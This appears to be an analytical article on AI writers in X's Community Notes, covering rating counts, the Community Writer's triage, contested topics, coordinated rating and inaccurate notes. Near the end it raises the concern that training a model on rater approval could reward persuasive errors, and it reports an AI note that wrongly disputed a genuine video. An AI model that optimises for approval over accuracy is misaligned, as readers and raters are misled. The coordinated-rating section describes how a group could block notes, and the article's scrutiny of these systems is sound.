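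The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything, including obscure spam that few others will see. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study appeared about twice as often as human notes overall.

Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias. Their AI writer had to wait until enough users had questioned a post, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first two-thirds of the time. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and a note with fewer ratings gets a lower score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 to 0.18.

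Raters seem to consider AI notes somewhat better than human ones, though the difference is smaller among right-leaning raters. In one version of Li and Bakker's analysis, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 rating scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. This matters because Community Notes requires support from both sides.

The raters' reasons also show that machines are bad at judging when a note is needed. Purnell found that people were less likely to call an unhelpful AI note biased or speculative than an unhelpful human one. But they gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6 percent of unhelpful ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4 percent on human notes. Some of these AI notes corrected jokes. Such notes may be accurate, but people still spend time rating them.

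AI hasn't made verdicts much faster. Among notes that got a verdict, Purnell found a median wait of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, and about a quarter took more than 15 hours. These waits don't include the time before the note was written. In June 2026, the median post was ten hours old when it reached the smallest feed for AI writers and three hours old when it reached the largest. The Community Writer can use the largest feed, and on posts where someone else also wrote a note, the Community Writer's note came first 60 percent of the time.

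### More notes on display, but no more raters

More writing has led to more displayed notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. People don't seem to have written much less, at least at first. Purnell found that they kept writing roughly 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month through February.

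The share of notes that X shows is still low and may have fallen. It was 9.6 percent over Purnell's seven months. In June, about 9 percent of the Community Writer's notes became Helpful. Since it wrote 41 percent of all notes and 52 percent of Helpful ones, the rate for all writers must have been about 7 percent, although some notes from the end of the month were still waiting for ratings. DiResta reports that 88 percent of notes are stuck at Needs More Ratings, a share that has been fairly stable for three years, so raters were already short of time before AI writers arrived. If that share stays the same while more notes arrive, raters settle more notes but also leave more unsettled.

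Purnell's totals work out to an average of about 79 ratings per note, nearly eight times the minimum of ten for a Helpful verdict. But the ratings are spread very unevenly. In June, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than ten, and the other 46 percent had enough ratings but no consensus. Purnell also found that a filter for notes supported mostly by one side had caught about two-thirds of undecided AI notes. Those notes need raters with different views more than they need more ratings.

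X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, is designed to conserve ratings. It first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a Helpful note, then discards most of the notes it drafts. In June it drafted notes for about 240,000 posts and published notes on 40,000 of them, and about 3,600 notes became Helpful. Once a note has three ratings, another model can delete it if it seems unlikely to become Helpful. The Community Writer produced 52 percent of Helpful notes with 22 percent of all ratings, or about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as all other writers needed.

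This is good triage, and most of it happens before a person sees anything. Its main drawback is that three or four early raters who dislike a note may get it deleted before anyone with a different view has read it. The deletion model does take the raters' viewpoints into account, and it acts on so few ratings only when its confidence is very high.

Purnell suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. According to the study, this could add about 6,200 Helpful AI notes to the existing 5,700. That estimate assumes that notes with few ratings are as good as those that received a verdict, which seems unlikely because contributors can skip notes they find unimpressive. The change would also make new writers wait longer for the ratings they need to build a record.

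Purnell also suggests letting AI programs rate notes, but counting their ratings less than people's. This would relieve the shortage but weaken the rule that makes machine writers acceptable. A program trained on past ratings would tend to approve whatever an AI writer trained on the same ratings produced.

### Contested topics

The requirement for agreement leaves some of the most disputed claims without a note. DiResta describes rumours in 2026 that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the rumours. Both people and AI programs wrote notes, but none got enough support to appear.

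Purnell replies that AI writers do better than people on divisive subjects, with 15.8 percent of their political notes appearing compared with 5.7 percent of human ones. That comparison has the same problem as Purnell's overall figures, because the two groups wrote about different posts. It also averages over all political notes, so it is weak evidence about claims that one side is determined to believe. Lowering the threshold would let more notes through on such claims, but it would give readers who distrust fact-checkers less reason to trust the notes.

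### Coordinated rating

A group can't easily get a note shown by voting together, because the model attributes one-sided support to viewpoint. It can block a note more easily. In the example above, 35 of 50 right-leaning raters supported note B. If nine more accounts with right-leaning records rated it unhelpful, that group's average would fall from 0.70 to 0.59 and the note's helpfulness from 0.45 to just under 0.40, so X wouldn't show it.

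Coordinated manipulation is a concern for Community Notes, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists a report on a "pro-Conservative influence operation" within the program. Li and colleagues say that Community Notes systems already limit how much any one account can affect the outcome and try to detect accounts that act together. Contributors also need a phone number and a track record, which makes new accounts harder to establish than they were on Digg. However, a patient group can build good records by rating ordinary notes honestly until it sees one it wants to block.

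### Persuasive notes that are wrong

A wrong note can also do harm before anyone approves it. Robinson, in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes an AI note that cast doubt on a video of a "No Kings" protest. The video really was from 2025, but screenshots of the note spread before enough people had rated it. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the early developer nathanpmyoung admits that the program "loves to say that something didn't happen" after seeing little of the evidence.

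The Community Writer has several filters to catch such mistakes, including one that compares images in a post with screenshots of the sources. Raters, who are the last check, marked the note "incorrect" in just under 32 percent of unhelpful ratings, and the rate was about the same for AI and human notes. But raters can only report mistakes they notice, and they have little reason to look for them in a fluent note with two working links.

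Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. That was before X allowed AI to write notes. X has since trained a version of its Grok model on what raters found helpful, and Li and colleagues warned that this kind of training could reward persuasive errors. A higher Helpful rate could mean that the notes have become more accurate or only that the model has learned what raters like. Independent fact-checkers could find out which by checking a random sample of Helpful notes without knowing who wrote them.
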